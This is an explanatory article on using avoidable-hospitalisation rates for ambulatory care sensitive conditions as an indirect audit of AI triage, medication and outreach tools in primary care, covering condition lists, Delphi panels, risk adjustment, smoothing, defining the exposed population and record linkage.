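# Avoidable-hospitalisation rates as an indirect audit of deployed AI systems

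## What avoidable hospitalisations measure, and why an AI system's failures are hard to count

An avoidable-hospitalisation rate is the number of hospital admissions in a given period for a defined list of illnesses, such as diabetes, asthma and heart failure, divided by the population at risk. Health services use it as an indirect sign of how well care outside hospital works, because they presume that good care prevents many of these admissions. That care now includes artificial intelligence (AI) software that sorts patients by urgency, identifies those at high risk or advises clinicians on treatment. Because hospitals routinely count admissions and almost nobody counts the software's failures, it is tempting to use admission rates to audit the software.

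In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman with heart failure has gained two kilograms in a week and now needs three pillows to sleep. She reports this on her general practice's online form. An AI triage tool, software that uses a patient's own account of her symptoms to recommend how urgently someone should see her, classes the request as routine and tells her to wait for an appointment. Nine days later an ambulance takes her to hospital, where doctors admit her with fluid on her lungs. The practice has a log entry for a routine request and the hospital has a discharge record coded for heart failure, but nothing links the two. Nobody has much reason to link them, since the hospital doctors never saw the form.

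An auditor would like a direct failure count, which is the number of times the AI system itself gave wrong or harmful output or failed to act. This patient would be missing from that count, but the hospital's figures include her admission. It can serve as a proxy outcome, meaning a recorded event that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe or count.

### How admissions became a measure of outpatient care

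Ambulatory care is care for people who are not staying in hospital, such as general practitioner (GP) appointments, outpatient clinics, vaccinations and online consultations. An ambulatory care sensitive condition (ACSC) is one for which health services presume that timely and effective outpatient care prevents many hospital admissions. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes three types in its guide *Using Administrative Data To Monitor Access, Identify Disparities, and Assess Performance*. The first is chronic conditions such as asthma, diabetes and heart failure, where good management can prevent the flare-ups that put people in hospital. The second is acute conditions such as cellulitis, a skin infection, where early treatment can stop the illness from becoming severe enough to need admission. The third is illnesses that vaccination can prevent altogether,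 such as tetanus and whooping cough, so any admission for them points to a serious failure.

Some hospitalisations counted as "avoidable" could not have been prevented because, as AHRQ points out, some patients, especially older and sicker ones, deteriorate even with the best possible care. The label also does not mean that the hospital was wrong to admit them, since they may well have needed a bed by the time they arrived. A single admission therefore proves very little, and any information comes from comparing rates between places, groups or periods.

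The indicator comes from American research in the early 1990s on access to care. Joel Weissman and colleagues identified 12 conditions for which they considered hospital admission potentially avoidable. Parchman and Culler (1994) report in *Primary care physicians and avoidable hospitalizations* that, for nine of these conditions, people who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes, were more likely to be hospitalised than people with private insurance.

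*Impact of socioeconomic status on hospital use in New York City* (Billings and colleagues, 1993) compared the city's neighbourhoods using hospital data for 1988. *Hospital admissions* (Gass, 2008) gives the figures: people in postcode areas with average incomes below $15,000 were 6.4 times as likely as people in richer areas to go into hospital for asthma, 6.3 times for diabetic coma, 5.3 times for bacterial pneumonia and 4.6 times for heart failure.

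*Ambulatory care-sensitive conditions*, a 2019 review of the indicator by Hodgson, Deeny and Steventon, notes that poor New York neighbourhoods had no matching rise in admissions for conditions on which earlier care has little effect, such as appendicitis. This made the result persuasive, because those admissions would have looked high too if poor New Yorkers had simply used hospitals more for everything, or if the census had missed many of them. An auditor can use the same kind of comparison, but it cannot rule out the possibility that poor areas simply had more asthma and heart failure. Billings and colleagues wrote that a lack of timely outpatient care "may" lead to the higher rates, and called for further work on the economic, structural and cultural factors involved.

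Governments adopted the measure anyway. Hodgson and colleagues report that the United States, England and Australia are among the countries that use it to monitor their health systems, and that the conditions on the English list account for about 14% of all emergency admissions. According to *Identifying ambulatory care sensitive conditions* (Martinho-Dias, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European office of the World Health Organization also endorse it, although the lists of conditions differ between countries.

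In Baltimore, AHRQ found that avoidable-hospitalisation rates among adults aged 40 to 64 were more than four times as high in low-income areas as in affluent ones. Among children, the ratio was 2.2. The agency suggested that public spending on children's access to care had narrowed the gap for them. This inference uses admissions to audit an intervention, but its weakness is that children and adults differ in many ways besides the programmes that serve them.

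Even a sound comparison doesn't show why a rate is high. As *Defining ambulatory care sensitive conditions for adults in Portugal* (2020) explains, people may be hospitalised because they could not get outpatient care, or because they got it and it did not work. Hodgson and colleagues think the indicator is popular in large part because few other datasets capture what outpatient care does for patients. Data on what AI systems do for their users is similarly scarce.

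### Why nobody has a count of the failures

American hospitals keep discharge records mainly to get paid, so the records exist even when nobody is measuring quality. No comparable process records an AI system's failures in outpatient care. The harm tends to appear later and in another organisation. It is also easy to mistake for something else. People with heart failure, for example, are hospitalised so often that one more admission doesn't stand out.

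*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) discusses a recent review of 22 studies of AI triage. Nineteen took place in emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care, but they used written test cases or interviews, and none had data on real patients in routine general practice. Studies of these tools usually measure safety as agreement with clinicians and leave out delayed diagnoses, avoidable emergency visits and harm to patients.

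Evidence on patient outcomes is also scarce for medical AI as a whole. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market by December 2025. The search found evaluations of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission for only three devices, 0.2% of the total.

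That leaves the reports the law requires once a product is in use. In the United States, if software legally counts as a medical device, manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" must report certain events to the FDA. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). User facilities include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres but not physicians' offices, according to a law firm's article, *Obscure FDA device reporting exemptions draw patient and provider concern*. This is a large gap for an audit of outpatient AI, because much of this software is used in physicians' offices.

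Europe relies on manufacturers as well. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires them to report serious incidents and any statistically significant increase in lesser ones. In June 2025, Great Britain brought in stricter rules on post-market surveillance, which also require manufacturers to report serious incidents. Under all these regimes, an incident report still depends on somebody noticing a problem and connecting it with the product.

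Few people in America seem to report failures of AI devices. Babic and colleagues matched 823 such devices with the FDA's public database of reports and found 943 reports for 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of them. None of the reports includes the location of the event, and about a third lack its date. Two are labelled "death", but neither narrative contains any indication that the device contributed to the death.

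In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against the calculation an auditor would want to make. It says the reports should not be used to work out rates of adverse events, follow rates over time or compare devices. Its reasons include under-reporting, the lack of any check that the device caused the event, and missing information on how often people use the device. Even if reporting were perfect, nobody could calculate a failure rate without knowing the number of uses. Babic and colleagues observe that the glucose monitor's 275 reports may only mean that its manufacturer is unusually conscientious.

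*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that provides direct evidence of under-reporting for medical devices in general. The study estimated that at least 12,000 adverse events were missing from the count after the FDA let some companies file late, incomplete or inaccurate information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) offers a hint of under-reporting for AI devices. Of the devices cleared up to July 2023, 5.2% had a reported adverse event after reaching the market, while manufacturers or the FDA recalled 5.8%, so some devices had a fault serious enough for a recall but no reported event. Both percentages are lower than for comparable devices without AI, which could mean that AI devices are safer or that people are worse at recognising their failures.

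The FDA may yet change its approach. It has made AI one of its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), and patients, providers and companies have sent it hundreds of comments on generative AI in medical devices (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). But better reporting forms and stricter deadlines would help only with failures that someone can recognise, and AI failures are often hard to recognise.

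Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%, when the patient turns out not to have it. Nobody can tell from this case whether the device malfunctioned, since its estimate left a 20% chance of no disease. Now suppose that it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease. The device is clearly wrong, yet no single patient's case would justify a report. The fault is visible only across the group, so a system that collects individual incidents will miss it however diligently people report.

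Failures to act are harder still to catch. A nurse may complain when a monitoring system does not send an expected alarm, but when a triage tool does not flag a patient whom nobody was worried about, there is nothing for anyone to complain about. Babic and colleagues describe a related case, in which doctors find a triage product useless and quietly ignore it. Poor usability is not normally a reportable event, so neither the manufacturer nor the regulator hears about it. Babic and colleagues compare the problem to criminal statistics that count arrests but omit offences for which nobody was caught.

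### What a clean sample can rule out

The obvious remedy is to have clinicians read through a random sample of consultations and count the failures themselves. This is worth doing, but it can reassure far less than people expect. Suppose that they review 10,000 consultations and find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

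(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/10,000.

By the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* cases without a failure is about 3/*n*. A review of 10,000 consultations that finds no failures is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per 10,000, or up to about 300 failures a year in a service with a million annual consultations.

GP practices in England received 8.3 million online consultations in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, according to official figures cited by Alamoudi and colleagues. Many of the systems that handled them contain no AI. But if a tool with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 had handled them all, it would have failed about 2,500 patients that month. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 consultations without finding a failure, which would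 take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers spot every failure in the cases they read. If they spot only half, the upper limit doubles, to 6 per 10,000. They may spot fewer than half if they see only the online form and the tool's answer. A reviewer who does not know about the ambulance nine days later might well agree that the heart-failure patient's request could wait.

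### From the AI's output to the rate

Admissions avoid some of these problems. Hospitals record them for their own reasons, for the whole population, and without anyone having to suspect the software. The price is distance. Between an AI system's output and an avoidable-hospitalisation rate lies a chain of six links, and the woman with heart failure passes along all of them:

1. **AI output.** The tool classes her request as routine.
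2. **Care given.** The practice goes along with it, and she waits. A receptionist who knew her might have overruled the tool and asked a GP to ring her that day.
3. **Course of the disease.** Fluid builds up over nine days. Another patient with the same delay might have got better, or become just as ill with no delay at all.
4. **Decision to admit.** A hospital doctor judges that she needs a bed. A doctor in a fuller hospital might have treated her for a few hours and sent her home.
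5. **Diagnosis code.** A clerk enters heart failure as the main diagnosis. With kidney failure in that field instead, she might have dropped out of the count.
6. **Rate.** Her admission joins all the others on the list, and the analyst divides the total by a population in which many people never used the tool.

A failure can stop having an effect at any link before the last, and many will. Some kinds never affect the first link. A tool that overlooks a slow-growing skin cancer, or sends a thousand healthy people to a GP unnecessarily, may do real damage without affecting admissions for heart failure or asthma. Other things also affect these links, and can change the rate even if the AI system stays the same. A shortage of GPs changes the care that people get, a bad winter changes the course of their illnesses, and a new coding rule changes the diagnosis in the record.

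The tool can also reduce avoidable hospitalisations by getting ill people seen sooner, so an audit has to allow for effects in both directions. It covers the exposed population, meaning the people whose care the AI system could have influenced, whether or not they used it. This includes a user's neighbour who waits longer for an appointment because the tool has filled the GP's morning with other patients. The audit question is whether this population's avoidable-hospitalisation rate differs from what it would have been without the system and, if so, whether the system caused the difference by changing the care people received.

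## Choosing which conditions to count

An auditor has to decide which admissions to count before comparing the exposed population's rate with what it would have been without the AI system. Many countries have ready-made lists, and the auditor will probably start from one of them. The people who drew up those lists had outpatient care as a whole in mind, but an AI system changes only a small part of it.

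### How a condition gets onto a list

The usual starting point is a set of five criteria that Martinho-Dias and colleagues attribute to two American teams, led by Leif Solberg and Joel Weissman, around 1990. A condition qualifies if:

1. earlier studies suggest that outpatient care affects admissions for it;
2. it causes at least 1 admission per 10,000 people a year;
3. it has a clear definition and clear diagnosis codes;
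4. good primary care could potentially prevent the admission;
5. patients do need a hospital once the problem occurs.

Although the list covers avoidable admissions, it requires that patients need a hospital. If hospital treatment is optional, the number of admissions depends largely on local habits, and a rise need not mean that anyone became more ill. The minimum of 1 per 10,000 excludes conditions too rare to matter for public health. This minimum is low for an audit, since a condition that only just meets it produces one admission a year in a practice with 10,000 patients.

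Hospital statistics can show whether a condition is common enough to include, but people have to judge whether care could have prevented an admission. Those compiling the lists therefore usually use the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers similar questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and sees the others' answers between rounds. This lets the experts change their minds without having to defer to the most senior member.

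Sundmacher, Fischbach and colleagues (2015), in *Which hospitalisations are ambulatory care-sensitive, to what degree*, describe how they did this in Germany. Their literature search found nine earlier studies with lists. They worried that a panel shown only old lists would reproduce them, so they also looked through the 100 commonest hospital diagnoses for those whose admission rates varied unusually widely between German states, which can be a sign of unequal access to care. This added 20 conditions and brought the total to 252 diagnosis codes. They then recruited 40 physicians, half from hospitals and half from outpatient practice, and ran three rounds:

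- **Round 1.** The physicians judged whether timely and effective outpatient care could prevent hospitalisation for each code. More than 70% said yes to 95 codes, which went straight to the last round, and more than 70% said no to 14, which dropped out. The physicians also proposed 66 codes of their own.
- **Round 2.** Each physician saw how their answers compared with everyone else's. The panel then voted on the undecided codes, mostly split into finer diagnoses, and on new proposals. Of these 295 codes, 171 passed and 124 dropped out.
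- **Round 3.** The panel voted again on the 258 codes that remained after merging. All of them passed, with tuberculosis lowest at 87%. By then 35 of the 40 physicians were still taking part.

The resulting list had 40 diagnosis groups, 22 of which Sundmacher and colleagues proposed as a core list. The panel also estimated what share of each group's admissions good care could prevent.

This procedure shows how the list was made, which is unclear for many other lists. It does not show that the list is right, and Sundmacher and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The near-unanimity in the last round is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the panel saw only codes that had already passed once. Afterwards, a committee of three physicians doubted whether back pain, depression and sleep disorders require hospital treatment. These conditions stayed on the full list but were flagged.

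### How much the lists differ

Other panels have produced quite different lists. In their March 2026 review, Martinho-Dias and colleagues found 12 studies that developed lists for European populations. The lists for general populations contain 263 different conditions between them. Across all the lists, the shortest has six conditions and the longest 64, and no condition appears on every list. This is partly because some lists cover only children or nursing-home residents. But even after the reviewers merged similar diagnoses into 114 broader groups, only nine groups appeared on more than two thirds of the lists. Those nine include diabetes, hypertension, chronic lung disease, skin infections, and influenza and pneumonia.

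The reviewers also found that no list explicitly met all five criteria. Some of the shortfall may lie in how studies described their methods, since Sundmacher and colleagues report using all five criteria. None of the studies used a primary care database, which is more worrying because the lists are supposed to measure primary care.

Some of the disagreement is reasonable. *Defining ambulatory care sensitive conditions for adults in Portugal* points out that the right conditions depend on what a country's health services do. Gangrene, for example, is on the Australian list, but Hodgson and colleagues cite research showing that it is too rare in England to be much use there.

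The table compares three national lists. The American one comes from AHRQ's *Quality Indicator User Guide* (2025), the English one from Hodgson and colleagues, and the Australian one from the HealthStats NSW (New South Wales) page *Potentially preventable hospitalisations*.

| | United States | England | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of list | 10 indicators for adults | Two indicators, one for chronic conditions and one for acute and vaccine-preventable ones | 22 conditions |
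| Chronic | Diabetes (four indicators), asthma in younger adults, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or asthma in older adults, hypertension, heart failure | Diabetes, asthma, COPD, hypertension, heart failure, angina, atrial fibrillation, anaemia, dementia, epilepsy, chronic hepatitis B | Diabetes, asthma, COPD, hypertension, heart failure, angina, anaemia, bronchiectasis, nutritional deficiencies, rheumatic heart disease |
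| Acute | Pneumonia, urinary tract infection | Urinary tract infection, cellulitis, dehydration and gastroenteritis, ulcers, dental conditions, ear, nose and throat infections, angina, convulsions | Urinary tract infection, cellulitis, some pneumonia, ulcers, dental conditions, ear, nose and throat infections, convulsions, pelvic inflammatory disease, eclampsia, gangrene |
| Vaccine-preventable | No separate group | Influenza, pneumonia, measles, whooping cough and others | Some influenza and pneumonia; other vaccine-preventable diseases |

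Lists that name the same condition may still count different patients. The English indicators count only emergency admissions, while the Australian definition has no such restriction. The Australian rules exclude asthma in children under four, and heart failure in patients who had certain cardiac procedures during their stay. Lists also change; for example, AHRQ retired its indicators for dehydration and angina in 2019. According to a notice on NHS Digital's *2.3.i Unplanned hospitalisation for chronic ambulatory care sensitive conditions*, a review delayed the update due in March 2023, so an auditor in England may have to calculate the rate from hospital records.

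Some lists are specific to emergency departments or nursing homes. AHRQ (2025) has five indicators for emergency department visits: dental conditions, asthma, back pain, and two broader groups of acute and chronic ACSCs. These are useful for an AI audit because they include patients who were treated and sent home, so they depend less on a doctor's decision to admit. The 2026 review includes a German list of 37 diagnoses for nursing homes. To audit a system that monitors nursing home residents, this list would be better than one for the general population.

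England also has a list of 14 "urgent care sensitive" conditions, set out in Nuffield Trust's *Potentially preventable emergency admissions* (2025). These are sudden problems that a health system should treat close to home whenever possible. They include falls in people aged 74 and over, non-specific chest pain, fever in young children, blocked catheters and hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Several are symptoms or events rather than diseases, which answers a complaint by Martinho-Dias and colleagues that GPs often decide whether to send someone to hospital from how the patient presents, before there is a diagnosis. Symptom triage software also has to work from how the patient presents, without a diagnosis.

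### How soon a lapse in care would show

How long an auditor has to wait depends on whether a condition is acute, chronic or vaccine-preventable. A kidney infection is acute, so a patient who isn't prescribed an antibiotic may be in hospital within days.

Chronic conditions vary widely in how soon a lapse in care leads to a hospital admission. Someone with heart failure who stops taking diuretics, the drugs that clear excess fluid, may need a hospital bed within days or weeks. Poorly controlled diabetes usually takes years to damage the kidneys or feet. AIHW's *Technical details*, which describes a version of the Australian indicator designed for general practice, counts care up to 30 years before the admission as relevant to long-term chronic conditions. That may be fair to GPs, but amputations that take ten years to develop are no use for auditing software that its developer replaces every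 year.

A missed vaccination has no effect on health until the person is exposed to the infection. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) reports that age-adjusted admissions for vaccine-preventable pneumonia and influenza rose from 15 per 100,000 people in 2020–21 to 74 in 2021–22, and suggests that Covid-19 restrictions had kept these infections down in the earlier year. A system that reminds patients to get vaccinated could therefore have failed throughout 2020–21 with little effect on admissions.

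### Matching the conditions to the AI system

In *The role of primary care in preventing ambulatory care sensitive conditions*, Sánchez Ruiz, Caminal Homar and colleagues set out to list these conditions for Europe and to specify which primary care activities did most to reduce admissions. An AI audit needs to link a single piece of software to admissions in the same way. For each condition, the auditor should be able to describe how the software would fail, how care would change as a result, and how soon a patient would end up in hospital. The time windows in the three cases below are rough clinical estimates, and a real audit would need to check them with doctors who treat these patients.

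A symptom triage tool affects how long people wait for care, and its most dangerous error is delaying someone who needs care promptly. The count should therefore cover conditions that a few days' delay can worsen enough to require admission, such as cellulitis, kidney infections, pneumonia, dehydration, and flare-ups of asthma, COPD and heart failure. Most of the harm should appear within two weeks of the patient's request and nearly all of it within 30 days. The tool could hardly affect admissions for measles, which depend on vaccinations years earlier, or for gradual kidney damage from diabetes.

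Some of this tool's worst failures would not change the count. If it tells a woman having a heart attack to wait until tomorrow, the delay could kill her without adding an admission, because she needed a hospital bed either way. Appendicitis raises a similar problem, but researchers disagree about whether to count it. At least four of the nine earlier lists that Sundmacher and colleagues found include it, while other researchers use it as an example of a condition on which earlier care has little effect. An auditor has to look for these failures in other data, such as deaths or how ill patients are when they reach hospital.

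Non-specific chest pain, from the English urgent-care list, seems a natural condition to add when auditing a triage tool, but a rise in these admissions could mean either that the tool is missing problems or that it is sending more people to hospital as a precaution. An auditor who includes it should say beforehand which of these they would take a rise to mean, and why.

A diabetes medication adviser, which recommends drugs and doses, can harm patients by recommending too much insulin or too little. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, often within hours, while too little lets blood sugar climb, which in type 1 diabetes can lead within days to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Mistakes with tablets may take weeks to show. An auditor might count admissions for either emergency within 30 days of a change in treatment, and admissions for uncontrolled diabetes within three months.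 Asthma and dental conditions don't belong on this list. The auditor should include heart failure if the adviser can recommend glitazones, a class of diabetes tablets that makes the body retain fluid.

An auditor using an existing list needs to check each code it includes under "diabetes". The German panel's diabetes codes include unspecified hypoglycaemia but not coma or ketoacidosis in type 1 diabetes, so an auditor who used them would miss many of the patients for whom the software had recommended too little insulin. AHRQ's diabetes composite combines short-term complications with amputations and other long-term ones, so most of the admissions it counted in the software's first year would result from care given long before.

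A tool that selects patients for outreach, such as regular calls from a nurse, gives no advice on treatment, so it can affect admissions only through the outreach. The right conditions to count therefore depend on what the nurses do. If they check weight, breathing and medicines in people with heart failure and COPD, the auditor should count those conditions and leave out cellulitis and dental problems. If they also offer flu vaccinations, the auditor should add influenza and pneumonia for the following winter. One missed call rarely puts anyone in hospital, but an overlooked patient loses months of support, so a window of perhaps three to twelve months after selection makes sense.

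Developers may have trained such a tool on one of these lists. *Big Data Analytics to Reduce Preventable Hospitalizations*, for instance, uses a definition developed for the German health system in models that predict avoidable admissions. The same list is suitable for checking whether the tool does its job, but it's a poor guide to whom the tool might harm, because patients whose illnesses are not on it may get low scores and lose their place in the outreach to somebody else. The auditor should add any other conditions that the outreach could help with, since overlooked patients are most likely to have one of these.

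The auditor could ask a panel of clinicians who know the software to go through the candidate conditions in a short Delphi exercise, judging which admissions a failure would cause and how quickly. Martinho-Dias and colleagues cite a recommendation that such panels have at least 20 members.

### Why a ready-made total can hide the effect

Adding up every condition on a national list would be simpler, and AHRQ combines its indicators into composites because larger numbers give more precise rates. But AHRQ warns in its guide that composites can mask important differences between their components. This is a serious problem when an AI system affects only one or two conditions.

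In Australia in 2021–22, hospitals recorded about 2,600 admissions per 100,000 people for the 22 conditions, according to AIHW. Heart failure accounted for 237 of them. An AI system that increased heart failure admissions by a fifth would have added about 47, less than 2% of the total. The rates for dental conditions, urinary tract infections and iron deficiency anaemia fell by a combined 53 that year, which would have hidden the increase in the total.

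Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. A diabetes adviser that raises doses may cause more hypoglycaemia and less ketoacidosis, leaving total diabetes admissions unchanged. The auditor can still combine conditions to get larger counts, but only conditions that the same failure would shift in the same direction within the same time window.

### Fixing the list before seeing the data

Auditors have a lot of freedom in tailoring the list of conditions, and their choice can determine whether the rate appears to rise or fall. Pinto, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison and Impact of Four Different Methodologies for Identification of Ambulatory Care*, applied four lists to the same 4.4 million hospital stays in Portugal. Between 2011 and 2015, the rate adjusted for age and sex rose by 6.1% on the American list, 5.5% on one from the Australian state of Victoria and 4.4% on a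 Portuguese one, but fell by 4.3% on the Canadian list. In the district of Portalegre, it rose by 12% on the American list and fell by 31% on the Canadian.

Both figures for Portalegre are correct, but they count different admissions. The Canadian list covers only seven chronic conditions and leaves out patients over 75 and those who died in hospital. If the district had introduced an AI system in 2012, its vendor could have used one published list to claim a major success, and its critics could have used the other to claim a serious failure, both from the same data.

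An auditor can mistake chance for an effect without any dishonesty. Suppose an AI system has no effect and an auditor tests each of the 22 Australian conditions separately at the usual 5% significance level. If the conditions vary independently, the chance of at least one falsely significant change is 1 − 0.95^22, or about 68%. The auditor can usually think of a reason afterwards why that condition should have responded.

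The auditor should therefore write down the list, with a date, before looking at any admissions data. The list should include more than the names of the conditions, because the rules for counting an admission vary. *Assessment of potentially avoidable hospitalizations in Ningxia, China* counts an admission only if the primary diagnosis is one of 14 conditions, whereas HealthStats NSW counts some vaccine-preventable diseases when they appear in any of 51 diagnosis fields. The list should specify the exact codes and diagnosis fields, the ages and exclusions, whether planned admissions count, the time window, and the direction of change that would suggest harm. It should also name comparison conditions, whose admissions outpatient care should barely affect. If a clinician later points out an overlooked condition, the auditor can still add it, as long as they also publish the result without it.

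## Calculating the rate and the amount of data an audit needs

Once the auditor has a dated list of conditions, they can calculate the rate using the method in AHRQ's *Quality Indicator Empirical Methods, v2025* (2025), the manual for free software that turns hospital records into avoidable-hospitalisation rates. The method's standard unit is the American county. Nearly all of the arithmetic also works for an AI system, but the auditor has to decide whose admissions to count and then find enough of them.

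### From hospital records to an observed rate

The numerator is the number of hospital stays in a year that meet the rules for a listed condition. Under AHRQ's *Prevention Quality Indicator 90 (PQI 90) Prevention Quality Overall Composite* (2024), a stay that fits two conditions counts only once. AHRQ excludes records that lack essential data and patients transferred from another hospital, whose illness would otherwise count twice. It also excludes some cases that outpatient care was very unlikely to have prevented. For heart failure, AHRQ's *PQI 08 Heart Failure Admission Rate* (2022) also excludes obstetric stays and stays that included a cardiac procedure.

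The denominator is the census estimate of the county's population in the same age range. AHRQ assigns each stay to the county where the patient lives, so a town doesn't look unhealthy just because it has a big hospital. Dividing one by the other gives the observed rate:

observed rate = admissions ÷ people at risk

An auditor can count either admissions or people admitted. Paul, Dik and colleagues (2018), in *Admissions for ambulatory care sensitive conditions*, analysed insurance claims for 13.2 million people in the Netherlands. In 2014 there were 89.8 admissions per 10,000 people, but about 73 people per 10,000 were admitted at least once, so there were roughly 23% more admissions than people admitted. Counting all admissions gives larger numbers, but a few very ill people can then change the rate a lot, and the simple formulas below treat every admission as a separate event.

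### Expected, risk-adjusted and smoothed rates

Suppose an AI system covers 50,000 adults, who have 520 avoidable hospitalisations in a year. Their observed rate is 1,040 per 100,000. If the rate in the reference population, such as the country as a whole, is 900 per 100,000, their rate is 16% higher. But the difference may exist only because these adults are older or poorer than average.

AHRQ deals with this by fitting a logistic regression, a statistical model that converts a person's characteristics into a probability, to the reference population. The characteristics are sex, age in five-year bands and, optionally, how poor the person's county is. The model gives each of the 50,000 adults a predicted probability of admission, and the sum of these is the number of admissions to expect:

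expected rate = sum of predicted probabilities ÷ people at risk

Say that the sum is 480, an expected rate of 960 per 100,000. An average population of 50,000 would have had 450 admissions, so age, sex and poverty account for 30 of the 70 extra admissions and leave 40 unexplained. The next step puts the result back on the scale of the reference population:

risk-adjusted rate = reference rate × observed rate ÷ expected rate = 900 × 520 ÷ 480 = 975

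The ratio of observed to expected admissions is 1.08. To estimate how much of the excess could be chance, AHRQ treats the expected number as fixed and considers only chance variation in the observed one. The standard deviation of a count of independent events is about its square root, here 23, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 475 to 565 admissions. Dividing by the expected 480 gives a ratio between 0.99 and 1.18. The excess may therefore be chance, but the interval also includes 85 more admissions than expected, so it would be wrong to report that the system is safe.

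The smoothed rate allows for this uncertainty by moving the risk-adjusted rate towards the reference rate:

smoothed rate = *w* × risk-adjusted rate + (1 − *w*) × reference rate

*w* = signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance)

Signal variance measures how much the true rates differ between areas. Noise variance measures how much one area's rate would vary by chance, and it shrinks as the population grows. With a weight of 0.6, the smoothed rate is 0.6 × 975 + 0.4 × 900 = 945. The standard deviation of the local rate due to chance is about 41 per 100,000, so a weight of 0.6 implies that the standard deviation of true rates between areas is about 50 per 100,000.

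AHRQ recommends smoothed rates for all comparisons. Smoothing helps when ranking counties, because the smallest ones would otherwise tend to rank highest and lowest by chance. In an audit, though, it can hide harm. If the same system covered only 5,000 adults, the weight on their own rate would fall to about 0.13. Even with admissions 50% above expectation, the smoothed rate would then be only about 959, or 6.5% above the reference. An auditor should report the risk-adjusted rate with its interval, and use smoothed rates only to decide which of many sites to look at first.

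AHRQ's software also lets users scale the predictions to match their own data instead of the reference population. If those data cover only people exposed to the AI system, the expected total will equal the observed total, which will hide any excess.

AHRQ does not adjust these rates for people's illnesses. This matters more when auditing an AI system than when comparing counties, because the practices that adopt the system may have unusually sick patients. Paul and colleagues found that, with other characteristics held equal, the odds of an avoidable hospitalisation were 5.3 times as high for people with heart failure as for people without it. Based on that figure, a population in which 2% have heart failure would have about 4% more avoidable admissions than one in which 1% do. An auditor with access to medical records should therefore add major illnesses to the model, but only those recorded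 before the system went live, since the system may change who gets a diagnosis. Even a good model does not account for other causes of change, such as a bad winter or a hospital with fewer beds.

### Who counts as exposed

An AI system's population is harder to define than a county's. People contact a doctor when they feel ill, so users of a triage tool will have more admissions than non-users whatever the tool does. This makes users a poor choice of population, even though the developer's log already lists them.

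Suppose a practice has 10,000 patients and 90 avoidable hospitalisations in a year. The 2,000 patients who used the tool had 50 of them, a rate of 250 per 10,000, and the other 8,000 had 40, a rate of 50 per 10,000. The rate among users is five times as high, but this could happen even if the tool had no effect, because sicker patients may be more likely to use it. If frail people instead find the online form too difficult and telephone, the users will be healthier than average and the tool will seem to protect them.

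Comparing users with similar users elsewhere doesn't fully solve this, because the tool can affect who becomes a user. Someone who gives up halfway through the form and ends up in an ambulance may not appear in the log. Patients who never used the tool but waited longer because of it won't appear either.

It is safer to count everyone registered with a practice from the day the tool goes live there. This is possible in countries where people register with a general practice, but in the United States researchers often have to infer from visits which practice a patient belongs to. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* assigned each patient on Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older people, to the primary care physician they visited most that year. This method leaves out anyone who did not see a primary care physician that year. In an audit of a triage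 tool, those are some of the people most likely to have come to harm, so the auditor should assign patients using visits from before the tool arrived.

People also join, move away and die. Ambetter Health, an American insurer, handles this in its *Heart Failure Admission Rate* by dividing admissions by months of membership, so someone who joins in October contributes three months. A rate of 900 admissions per 100,000 people a year is the same as 75 per 100,000 person-months. An auditor can count each patient's time from the system's launch at their practice until the patient leaves or the practice switches the system off, and then add the time window chosen for the condition.

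The count should exclude some admissions at the edges of this period. An American measure for individual providers, reproduced by MDinteractive, excludes admissions before a patient's first visit if the patient had not seen the provider in the previous year. It also excludes admissions within 10 days of leaving hospital, and adjusts the denominator accordingly. A readmission two days after discharge probably has more to do with the hospital than with a GP's software.

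Counting everybody avoids the bias but dilutes the effect, because most registered patients will have had little contact with the system. One compromise is to restrict the audit to a group defined before launch, such as everyone already diagnosed with heart failure. These patients have a higher admission rate, the system affects a larger share of them, and the auditor can identify similar patients in practices without the system.

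### Linking the records

The auditor needs at least three sets of records: the practice's list of registered patients, with dates; the AI system's log, with the time, the model version, the output and what staff did next; and the hospital's discharge records. The patient list and the discharge records are enough to calculate the rate. The log shows which version was running and lets the auditor examine individual cases later.

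A national patient number makes linkage fairly simple. Without one, the auditor has to match people by name, date of birth and address, and some matches will fail. A failed match removes an admission from the numerator but leaves the person in the denominator, so the rate comes out too low. If 5% of admissions go unmatched in practices with the AI system and none elsewhere, the system will seem to have prevented 5% of admissions, which is as large as the effects many auditors will be looking for.

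Public statistics don't solve this problem. HCUPnet, AHRQ's online source of hospital statistics, requires users to agree not to link its data with identifiable records from other sources, according to AHRQ's *What's New*. They must also agree not to use analysis to uncover or publish counts of 10 or fewer. An American auditor will usually need access to records from an insurer, a state agency or a health system that runs both clinics and hospitals.

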